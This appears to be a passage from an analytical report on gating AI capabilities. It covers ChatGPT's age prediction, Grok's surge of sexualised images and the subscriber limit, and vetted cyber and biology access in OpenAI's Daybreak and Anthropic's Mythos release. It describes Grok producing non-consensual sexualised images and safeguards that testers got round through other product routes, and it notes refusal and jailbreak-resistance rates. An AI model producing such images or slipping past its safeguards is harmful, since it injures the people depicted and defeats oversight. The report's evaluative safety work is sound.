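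OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that when its age-detection system wasn't confident, it would treat the user as under 18. This threshold favours false blocks over false passes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teen version and objected that proving their age would invade their privacy.

Age prediction was also meant to allow an "adult mode", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. The mode was expected to let adults generate erotica and violent depictions with ChatGPT's text, image and video tools, while deepfakes and other non-consensual content would remain banned.

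OpenAI confirmed a second delay to its "adult mode" on 6 March 2026, according to *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026). The company said other work had a higher priority. It then postponed the mode indefinitely but said it was still coming, The Decoder reported.

By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that the age prediction system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. Together these figures imply that the system could have given some 12 million minors access to erotica, though not all of them would have asked for it.

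The 12% is hard to interpret because the reports don't give the false block rate that went with it or the ages of the minors. Without the false block rate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have halved the false passes without wrongly blocking too many adults. The ages matter because a system that misjudges 12% of 17-year-olds is much less worrying than one that misjudges 12% of 13-year-olds. Assessors also can't compare the figure directly with NIST's, which came from photographs of different people.

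The order of ChatGPT's age checks is a problem at any error rate. Ofcom's non-exhaustive list of methods that can be highly effective includes matching a photo ID and estimating age from a face, but not predicting it from account behaviour. ChatGPT starts with that prediction and uses the listed methods only when somebody appeals. An adult placed in the teen version has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult doesn't, and so never faces the stronger check. OpenAI could have fixed this by requiring an ID or a selfie from everyone who wanted adult mode, but it would then have had to collect one from every adult who used it.

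OpenAI's own wellbeing council unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan mentions concern inside the company that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Even a flawless age check would not have addressed this, because adults can become dependent too. Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, questioned how OpenAI would keep children away from adult material and accused it of "using people like guinea pigs", in comments that Fortune relayed from the BBC.

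While adult mode is on hold, a false pass is also less harmful, because a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT and not one that writes erotica on request. An assessor can give OpenAI some credit for the age prediction that is running now. That credit shouldn't carry over to adult mode if it launches, because the same error rate would then give minors access to erotica.

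If it does launch in Britain, the rules that apply will also depend on the format. Ofcom notes that the duties for services publishing their own pornography exclude text-only material. They would apply to erotic images and videos from ChatGPT, but not to erotic stories.

### What cards and identity documents prove

A payment can serve as an age check only if minors can't get that payment method. Ofcom explains that people in the UK must be 18 to get a credit card, and that issuers have to verify this. Debit cards have no such limit, so a subscription that accepts them is not an age check, though it may deter abuse. Americans sometimes call debit cards "credit cards", so a company that says it requires a credit card may also accept debit cards.

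A valid credit card shows only that the cardholder is an adult, and the user could be the cardholder's child. Identity documents have the same weakness unless the company compares the photograph with a live image of the user and can detect forgeries.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth entered by the user | The user typed an adult's date of birth | The user's real age |
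| Debit card | Someone has a bank account | The user's age and whether the card is theirs |
| Credit card (UK) | The cardholder is an adult | Whether the user is the cardholder |
| Photo ID matched to a live face | The user is the person on an adult's document | Who uses the account later |
| Facial age estimation | The user looks old enough | The user's actual age, especially near the threshold |
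| Prediction from account behaviour | The account is used as an adult might use it | Who is using it, and their actual age |

All of these checks happen at one moment, and people share devices and accounts. Ofcom suggests that some services repeat the checks, which makes them more robust but requires handling more personal data.

### Privacy and exclusion

Checks that give stronger proof of age or identity also tend to collect more personal data. A user who uploads a passport gives the company or its contractor a name, a date of birth and a photograph. If the check unlocks pornography, even the record that a named person passed it is sensitive, and a leak could do serious harm.

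Some methods share or keep little personal data. With open banking, the user's bank tells the service only whether the user is over 18. Most vendors of age estimation in the Australian trial didn't keep the biometric data, and two could process the image on the user's own device. But the trial found providers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The evaluators warned that this could lead to "unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data", according to Biometric Update. An assessor should ask what data the company keeps and for how long, because two checks with the same error rates can differ greatly in what a breach would expose.

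Exclusion is harder to measure. Young adults are the most likely to fail a facial estimate, because the challenge age stops them by design. They then need a document or a credit card, and some have neither. Ofcom tells companies to consider offering alternatives when a method works well for only some users, but an alternative doesn't help a 19-year-old who also lacks the documents it requires.

A test can easily miss adults who cannot or will not show a passport. If evaluators recruit only volunteers who have one, the fallback will appear to work for nearly every adult. If they count only completed checks, they leave out adults who close the page when asked for a passport, as some of ChatGPT's users presumably did. The service cannot distinguish those adults from minors who gave up, so evaluators have to follow testers whose ages they know and count everyone who started.

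## Measuring whether misuse fell: the limits on Grok's image generation

Error rates show whether a check admits the right people, but not what those people do afterwards. Finding out whether an access restriction reduced misuse requires counting the misuse before and after it. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most people use image generators in private. Grok was an exception in the winter of 2025–26. Its account on X posted images publicly, in reply to the users who had asked for them, so journalists and researchers could collect and count them. Even so, they learned much more about the surge in sexualised images than about how the subscriber limit affected it.

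### The surge

In late December 2025, X users began flooding Grok with requests to alter photographs of real people, often to put a woman in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

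Not all of these images were sexual, and four sources estimated how many were. Conger and colleagues made one estimate for the New York Times, and Bouchaud (2026) made another in *Grok Unleashed* for AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that investigates algorithms. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's posts for a day, as reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its figures.

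| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model sorted 20,000 collected images; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysis of the images Grok's account posted | About 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour; 85% of Grok's images sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1–7 January; people reviewed a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
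| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images sampled from 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children |

The shares range from 41% to 85%, probably in large part because the groups used different criteria. Conger and colleagues counted only women and called their estimate conservative. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

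CCDH's estimate works out to about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, the Times's to about 8,300 and Oh's to 6,700. The estimates are of the same order of magnitude, which was enough to show that there was a problem. But an assessor can't use one group's figure as the "before" and another's as the "after". Going from Oh's rate to CCDH's would look like a 70% increase, even though CCDH's period includes the day Oh studied.

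The figure for children is uncertain because CCDH extrapolated it from only 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a stranger's age from a picture adds more error.

None of the four groups measured consent. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, observed that a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult content creators asking Grok to undress their own pictures for attention. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, though this includes requests unrelated to images. Most of the sexualised images were probably non-consensual, but the three million figure covers all sexualised images, so it can't be used as a count of non-consensual images or of victims.

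The December figures also give a baseline. If Bouchaud's 53% held for the nine days before Musk's post, Grok was already producing around 18,000 images of people in minimal attire a day. A later count that had only returned to that level would still look like a large improvement over the first week of January.

### The subscriber limit

On the night of 8 to 9 January, Grok's account began telling non-subscribers that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Both had previously been free on X, within daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A subscription cost $8 a month.

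The limit was much narrower than that message implied. CNN (2026) found that it seemed to apply only when someone tagged Grok in a post on X. Any user could still edit pictures with a button on X, and Grok's separate app and website still generated images for free.

Closing the public route could still matter. According to The Star, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that Grok made abuse unusually easy because it was free and had distribution built in. Making a nude of someone in an app is a violation even if it is never shared, but it is worse for one to appear under the victim's own post, where her followers can see it. The limit reduced the number of people who could do this, but subscribers' images remained visible to everyone on X, as 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* noted.

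### The argument from accountability

On 14 January, X said that limiting image generation to subscribers added a layer of accountability and helped to identify people who misused the tool (Agarwal, 2026, *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*). Subscribers have given the company their name and payment details (Gilmour, 2026, *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users*). Musk had already warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

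Downing Street's complaint that X had turned unlawful images into a "premium service" is an objection to selling the capability at all. It would still apply if misuse had fallen by 90%, so it doesn't really answer this argument.

Henry Ajder does answer it. He told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods, so the company may hold details that identify nobody. His objection is strongest for determined offenders and weaker for people who joined in on impulse and wouldn't go to the trouble. But many of the impulsive users were already making their requests in public, which suggests that they weren't very worried about who saw.

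Accountability also depends on the company acting on the details. A 23-year-old student called Maddie told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported edited images of her to X and heard nothing back. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it had found no violation, according to The Star. Having that user's billing address would not have helped her. Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, complained to Nolan that the limit put the burden on victims to go to the police, and on the police to track people down.

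More fundamentally, the limit didn't make people who subscribed before 9 January any more accountable than they had been during the surge, because X already had their payment details. Payment details could add a deterrent only for people who subscribed afterwards. St Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, a status that X sells with its subscriptions. That is one person's impression, but it suggests a test. If payment details deter misuse, subscribers should have requested fewer sexualised edits during the surge than free users who were equally keen on the image tool. The four estimates don't separate subscribers from free users.

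### How much a subscriber limit can remove

The Guardian cited figures of about 300 million monthly users of X and between 2.2 and 2.6 million subscribers. Subscribers were therefore between 0.7% and 0.9% of users, and under 1% of users kept access to the public replies. (The share who kept access to Grok's image tools in some form was far higher, because of the button, the app and the website.)

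It is tempting to conclude that a limit excluding 99% of users removes 99% of misuse. This would follow only if subscribers and free users had made sexualised images at the same rate. Most people on X never asked Grok for one, so excluding them achieved nothing. What counts is the share of the images that the excluded users had been making:

Reduction = (1 − subscribers' share of misuse) × (1 − share of the excluded users' misuse that continues)

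The second factor accounts for people who subscribe so they can continue, or who switch to another product. The formula assumes that existing subscribers behave as before.

If subscribers had made 40% of the sexualised images, the limit could prevent at most the other 60%. If the excluded users then continued a quarter of their misuse elsewhere or under a new subscription, misuse would fall by 45%.

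| Subscribers' share of misuse before the limit | Reduction if all excluded users stop | Reduction if a quarter of their misuse continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% |
| 40% | 60% | 45% |
| 70% | 30% | 23% |

The 40% is only an illustration. For it to be true, the average subscriber would have had to make 75 to 90 times as many sexualised images as the average free user. That ratio is plausible because the average free user made practically none. Subscribers also had higher usage limits, while free users had a daily cap, so subscribers' share of the images was probably well above their 1% share of the accounts. Their actual share of the images is the most useful figure that outsiders lack.

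Even a large percentage reduction can leave a lot of abuse. Removing 60% of the images that Oh counted would leave about 2,700 an hour. The other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour on the day she studied.

These percentages apply only to Grok's public replies. To get the reduction in all misuse of Grok, an assessor has to multiply them by the *coverage*, the share of misuse that happens in the restricted products. If half of all sexualised editing with Grok had happened in public replies, a 60% reduction there would be a 30% reduction overall, before counting anyone who switched to the app.

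### What happened after the limit

The number of public images seems to have fallen quickly. An Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes*, described a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes on 9 January compared with a few days earlier. Conger and colleagues, who charted Grok's images by day, wrote that the limit had significantly reduced the number of images, but gave no figure in their text. *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem*, a brief item from The Verge, likewise reports that the undressing tailed off but didn't stop completely.

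Three newsrooms noticed a fall, which is decent evidence that it happened but poor evidence of its size. The Times's daily totals cover every kind of image, and excluding most users would reduce harmless images too, so a drop in the total doesn't show that sexualised images dropped by the same proportion. CCDH's estimate doesn't show the size of the fall either, because its sample ended on 8 January.

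Reports also differed on what subscribers could still do. Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that he was seeing the same kinds of prompts and the same kinds of results, "just fewer than before", according to The Daily Dot. That is consistent with a limit that reduced the number of users without changing the model. But NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reported that Grok's account had also apparently stopped making sexualised deepfakes on the same day that image generation became a paid feature. *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 14 January the account was responding differently to image requests in general, even from subscribers.

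These accounts could all be right if xAI was adjusting the system from day to day, or if a new filter caught only some requests. Either way, xAI probably changed what Grok would generate within days, and possibly hours, of changing who could use it.

### The block on revealing clothing

On 14 January X announced the two changes that Ofcom welcomed: a filter to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and a location restriction for X users in places where such images are illegal. X didn't name those places.

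Several groups then asked Grok for images to test what it would produce. These tests differ from the January counts, which measured how many images people made.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the largest test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the people shown hadn't agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

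On 27 and 28 January the reporters tried again, and Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change in the model, a change in policy or chance. By a simple calculation, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The data are consistent with anything from a slight rise in the rate to a fall of about 30 percentage points, even before allowing for some prompts not being independent of each other.

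The Reuters reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how Grok handled the most serious requests. Other testers found that the answer depended on the product:

- Bouchaud told reporters that Grok's website could still generate photorealistic nudity that Grok on X would not, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*.
- WIRED's own reporters, using free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States, got Grok to remove the clothing from pictures of two men.
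- Another reporter tested Grok on photographs of himself and got intimate images for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.
- On X, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, Conger and colleagues found.

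The first three results are less surprising given the wording of X's statement, in which X promised changes to "the Grok account" and never mentioned the app or the website. The location restriction also covered Grok only on X. In Britain, the app did ask a WIRED reporter for a year of birth before it undressed a picture of a man.

The swimsuits show how a count can depend on its definitions. CCDH's definition would probably include a one-piece swimsuit because it is swimwear, while X may have regarded it as permissible. A company and a critic could look at the same images in February and honestly disagree about whether the problem had nearly gone or only the clothing in the images had changed.

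The tests show that xAI hadn't fixed the model by late January. They are consistent with the reports of a large fall in public images, because a system that still complies with four out of five requests will post far fewer images if the number of people asking falls by 90%.

### Why the fall can't all be credited to the subscription

Even if someone had a good count from 13 January and it was 80% lower than the count from 6 January, the subscriber limit would be only one possible explanation, because several other things happened that week.

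xAI seems to have changed what Grok would generate for subscribers, as described above. Governments were condemning X and threatening action, and Musk and X were warning users about the consequences, all of which may have scared some people off. (Publicity can also attract people who had never heard of the feature.) Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. Indicator expected the bikini requests to peter out anyway as the trend passed and removals caught up. Removals complicate the counting as well, because a researcher who collects old posts weeks later will miss those that X has since deleted.

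The fading of the trend makes the restriction's effect especially hard to measure, because companies restrict a feature when the scandal is at its worst, and misuse at its peak will usually decline whether or not anyone acts. If sexualised images were running at 100,000 a day, would have fallen to 50,000 without the restriction, and actually fell to 20,000, a before-and-after comparison would attribute an 80% reduction to the restriction, when it removed 60% of the images there would otherwise have been.

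The subscriber limit is even harder to assess after 14 January, because the new filter applied to subscribers too. A perfect filter would have stopped sexualised edits by all users, so the limit could reduce misuse further only where the filter failed. xAI also appears to have later cut free access to Grok's own image tool. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* describes free users finding the tool effectively locked behind a payment, though CTech couldn't establish whether this was a policy or a fault, so a January test of the website may no longer reflect what free users can do.

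### The data that would separate the causes

xAI could probably answer the question from its own records. It would need daily numbers of sexualised edits of real people for several weeks before and after 9 January, separated by product and by whether the user already subscribed before the limit.

The measurement depends on existing subscribers, because their access didn't change on 9 January. If they made fewer sexualised images afterwards, something other than the limit must have caused the decline, such as new refusals, bad publicity or boredom. Their decline is therefore an estimate of what would have happened to free users without the limit. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*.

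This example with invented numbers starts from Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour and again assumes that subscribers made 40% of them.

| | Before | After, as observed | After, without the limit (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing subscribers | 2,680 | 1,340 | 1,340 |
| Free users | 4,020 | 0 | 2,010 |
| Total | 6,700 | 1,340 | 3,350 |

The total fell by 5,360 images an hour, or 80%. Subscribers' output halved, so free users' output would presumably have halved even without the limit. On that assumption, the other changes account for 3,350 of the drop and the limit for the remaining 2,010. A company that credited its subscriber limit with the whole 80% drop would be overstating the limit's effect more than twofold.

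The method assumes that the other changes affected both groups equally, which may be wrong. Subscribers might have been keener and slower to lose interest. To test the assumption, analysts could check whether the two groups' output rose and fell together before 9 January. They would also have to follow the free users who lost access. If some of them subscribed on 10 January and carried on, or moved to the app, the images they made should count in the "after" figure for free users, which would then be above zero.

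A fixed set of test prompts, run daily from a subscriber's account starting before 9 January, would have shown when the model's behaviour changed. Reuters ran two similar batches of prompts, but both came after the announcement.

Where a company won't share its records, researchers can compare the affected service with others. In one method, *synthetic control*, they weight several unaffected services so that, combined, they closely follow the affected service up to the event. The combination then serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the event. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses this method to study how the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law against non-consensual intimate images, affected the forum 4chan. After the Act passed, a 4chan board for "adult requests" averaged about 3,294 more posts than its synthetic control,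 and 86.1% of a hand-labelled sample were requests for synthetic sexual images of people without their consent.

The 4chan study has the same timing problem as the Grok case. A separate incident had affected the forum two weeks before the Act passed, and the board was already below its synthetic control before then. For Grok, the natural comparison is with the other undressing sites that Oh monitored, but this would overstate the limit's effect if users whom X excluded moved to those sites and raised their numbers.

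Access to data is the other obstacle. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, complained in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked the group's research into the problem. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues noted that an appeal was still pending in January 2026. The litigation may discourage smaller groups from attempting similar research.

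Bouchaud had traced his 20,000 images to 8,500 accounts, and X shows a blue check mark beside the names of premium subscribers. An outsider who had recorded those marks at the time could still estimate what share of the sexualised images came from people who were already paying. The remaining share is the most that the subscription requirement could have removed from Grok's public replies.

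## Judging access for vetted professionals in cybersecurity and biology

Grok's subscriber limit sorted people by whether they had paid, which is a poor guide to what they would do with an image tool. The case for vetted access is much stronger, because a person's job and purpose can determine whether a request is harmful, and the developer can't reliably learn either from the request.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for code to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a web server. A hospital's security engineer would use the code to decide how urgently to patch the server, and a criminal would use it to break in. A filter can judge only the wording of the request, so it must refuse both people or help both.

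In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers often ask such questions, but the answer could also help someone modify a virus. Malicious users can claim in the chat to be researchers, so Wybitul wants evidence from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an ID check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

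### Matching credentials to content

Under Wybitul's proposal, the developer refuses ambiguous requests by default and lets users unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves:

1. Experts divide a field into categories. They break a broad activity, such as growing a dangerous pathogen, into separate pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece serves harmless or harmful ends.
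2. The developer decides what proof each category requires. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology needs none, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model is answering, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up whether this user has the proof for that category.
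5. If so, the user gets the answer. If not, the system refuses and names the missing proof. Where the classifier is unsure, the system can let the answer continue with extra logging and review.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wybitul also had the developer log what verified users do and refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

The classifier matters as much as the vetting, because if it labels a dangerous answer as basic biology, the system never checks the user's credentials. Wybitul considers three ways to build one. A developer could train separate models for different users, which would keep sensitive knowledge out of the ordinary model but might mean maintaining dozens of them. It could confine sensitive knowledge to small modules within one model and check the user's credentials whenever a module activates, an idea that was still entirely theoretical. Or it could adapt the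 filters companies already run. Wybitul acknowledges that nobody had validated any of these methods for sorting answers by risk, so the paper's title is an overstatement.

A developer could use such a system in two opposite ways, and they deserve different credit.

A developer could use verification to unlock answers that it currently refuses to everybody. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, since legitimate users can either accept the refusal as before or get verified, and argues that safety need not suffer if verification deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But unlocking refused answers can only add risk, as can Anthropic's exemptions from its filters, even if the benefits are worth it.

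The developer could instead require verification for answers that anybody can get today. This makes misuse harder, but legitimate users have to prove that they are legitimate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is an average over all users, though, and biologists would bear nearly all of the burden. Some live in countries that don't issue the right certificate, and Wybitul would have them approved manually.

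### Giving defenders a head start

Under the 2025 cybersecurity proposal described earlier, with its scale from promoting access to denying it by default, developers would go beyond letting professionals through and deliberately favour defenders. If a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, defenders who rely on that developer go without it, while attackers may still use a slightly weaker open-weight model, steal a strong one or, in the case of some states, build their own.

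The developer would first assess what the model can do and choose a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software. It would then select defenders by how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them. These criteria can easily conflict. Patients depend heavily on a small hospital, for example, but it may have nobody who can keep a dangerous tool secure. Under one suggested scheme, the model's owner, perhaps a government, would avoid this conflict by running test attacks for other organisations. The hospital would learn its weaknesses without having access to the model.

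A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent model, and there is some evidence that they can. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. But OpenAI's own staff found these flaws, so the result doesn't show how much its vetted customers achieve.

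### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. OpenAI described them as follows at the end of November 2026:

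| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Adults, businesses and governments | Businesses and other enterprises; a few individuals have access as exceptions |
| Intended work | Secure coding and ordinary defence | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled research into flaws |
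| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

OpenAI verifies an individual's identity with a government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. OpenAI also considers how risky the applicant is and whether they could improve security for others.

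Individuals also need a paid plan, but OpenAI says that no purchase or contract guarantees access. Payment is therefore one condition among several, whereas for Grok it was the only one. OpenAI still has a financial reason to approve people, because it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026). Its approval rate therefore deserves the same suspicion as a paywall.

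Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their customers. OpenAI monitors use, and approval doesn't include "zero data retention", a separate arrangement that limits what the company stores. Customers who have that arrangement must set up an alternative safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber and must connect from approved network addresses.

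Individuals lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key, a physical device for signing in. OpenAI says they must then fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI can also withdraw access over policy decisions. People who lose access can still use ChatGPT with the standard safeguards, so withdrawal is fairly mild, and OpenAI should be more willing to use it.

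The vetting has already gone wrong at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It said the error was its own. OpenAI didn't state in its notice how many accounts were affected or how many, if any, belonged to people who should have failed. Removing access suggests that OpenAI no longer trusted those approvals, so it would be reasonable to ask for both numbers.

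In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had wrongly rejected their application for personal research even though the ID check had succeeded. The researcher said Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted them instantly. One unverified account can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that two companies can vet the same applicant and reach different decisions.

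### The limits on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 with safeguards against cyber misuse, and gave its full cyber capabilities only to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune reported that they include the US government and other organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't check whether the selection was sensible. OpenAI had been somewhat more open with the government in June, when it told officials which partners were taking part before previewing GPT-5.6 to them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

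OpenAI said on 1 September that Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced work after the testers. Nearly three months later, most Blue users still had Astra's standard safeguards, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less often only for Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They may be right, but OpenAI is at least tightening access as its models become more dangerous, as a graduated scheme should.

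Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. This could reduce misuse without requiring anything of ordinary users, but it works only on people OpenAI already has reason to suspect.

### What the published figures measure

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI tested how often its models complete requests for advanced cyber work, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it.

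These figures show what each approval unlocks, and so how much harm a wrong approval could do. On these requests, a criminal would gain almost nothing from Blue access but nearly everything from Red. Blue access could still help attackers, because they need to find flaws too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Blue access raised the completion of tasks involving finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100% for both Sol and Astra.

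Other numbers are easy to mistake for evidence about vetting:

- Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That measures what a malicious user could gain.
- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber refusals, up from 59% for Sol. This matters indirectly, because there is little point in vetting people for a capability if anyone can coax it out of the public version.
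- GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time in a simulated test, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. But the test is of the model's conduct, and a model can stay perfectly within bounds that a criminal has set.

OpenAI makes fairly modest claims for vetting. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI describes the extra information it collects as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says it relies on this information in combination with other safeguards. Its threat model for Astra includes criminals taking over trusted accounts and approved users going beyond their permission.

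No outside test of Daybreak's vetting appears to be public. With OpenAI's agreement, testers could submit applications that ought to fail and count how many are approved. Genuine researchers without a famous employer could also apply, to see how many OpenAI turns away. Testers with approved accounts could then break the rules in a harmless, agreed way and time how long OpenAI takes to notice. That detection time may be the most useful measurement, since OpenAI reviews an application once but the user can keep working for months.

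### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to VKTR, Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release, and shared it with about a dozen trusted enterprise partners. That group is far smaller than Daybreak's.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, despite the restrictions, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

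If the report is right, even flawless vetting of Anthropic's partners would not have prevented this. A dozen partners can have thousands of employees, and the developer's suppliers add more people whom nobody vetted as users. A company that describes its restriction by the number of customers should also say how many people can reach the model. Anthropic deserves no credit for the group's intentions, even if they were harmless. It also deserves no credit for its monitoring, because the group reportedly still had access when the press found out, and a release this small should be easy to monitor.

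Anthropic later paired its Mythos and Fable models, giving them different safeguards. Each model in such a pair needs its own assessment. Preventing misuse of the model with weaker safeguards depends more on vetting, and a good result for the other model doesn't apply to it. But vetting is less useful if malicious users can get the same help from the model with stronger safeguards, since they then have no reason to apply for the other.

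### Exemptions in biology

As described earlier, Anthropic's policy lets vetted users bypass its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Such exemptions are needed because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 0.978 for not refusing harmless biology requests, compared with 0.989 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If those scores are the share of requests not refused, Astra wrongly refused about 2%, roughly twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

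Biology has an advantage over cybersecurity because many laboratories already need certificates to handle dangerous pathogens, which gives a developer something official to check. But a certificate shows that someone can work safely, not that they mean no harm, and trained biologists are the people best able to misuse a model's answers. OpenAI lists insiders among the threats it considers.

Wrongly approving a malicious user may also do more damage than an occasional filter failure. OpenAI is less worried about a single bad answer, because it expects that somebody making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that help hard to get. An exemption from the filters removes much of this difficulty, so the approved user can return for help at every step.

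The head-start argument is also weaker in biology. A security team can often patch a newly discovered software flaw within days or weeks, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and distribute.

### When one false pass is too many

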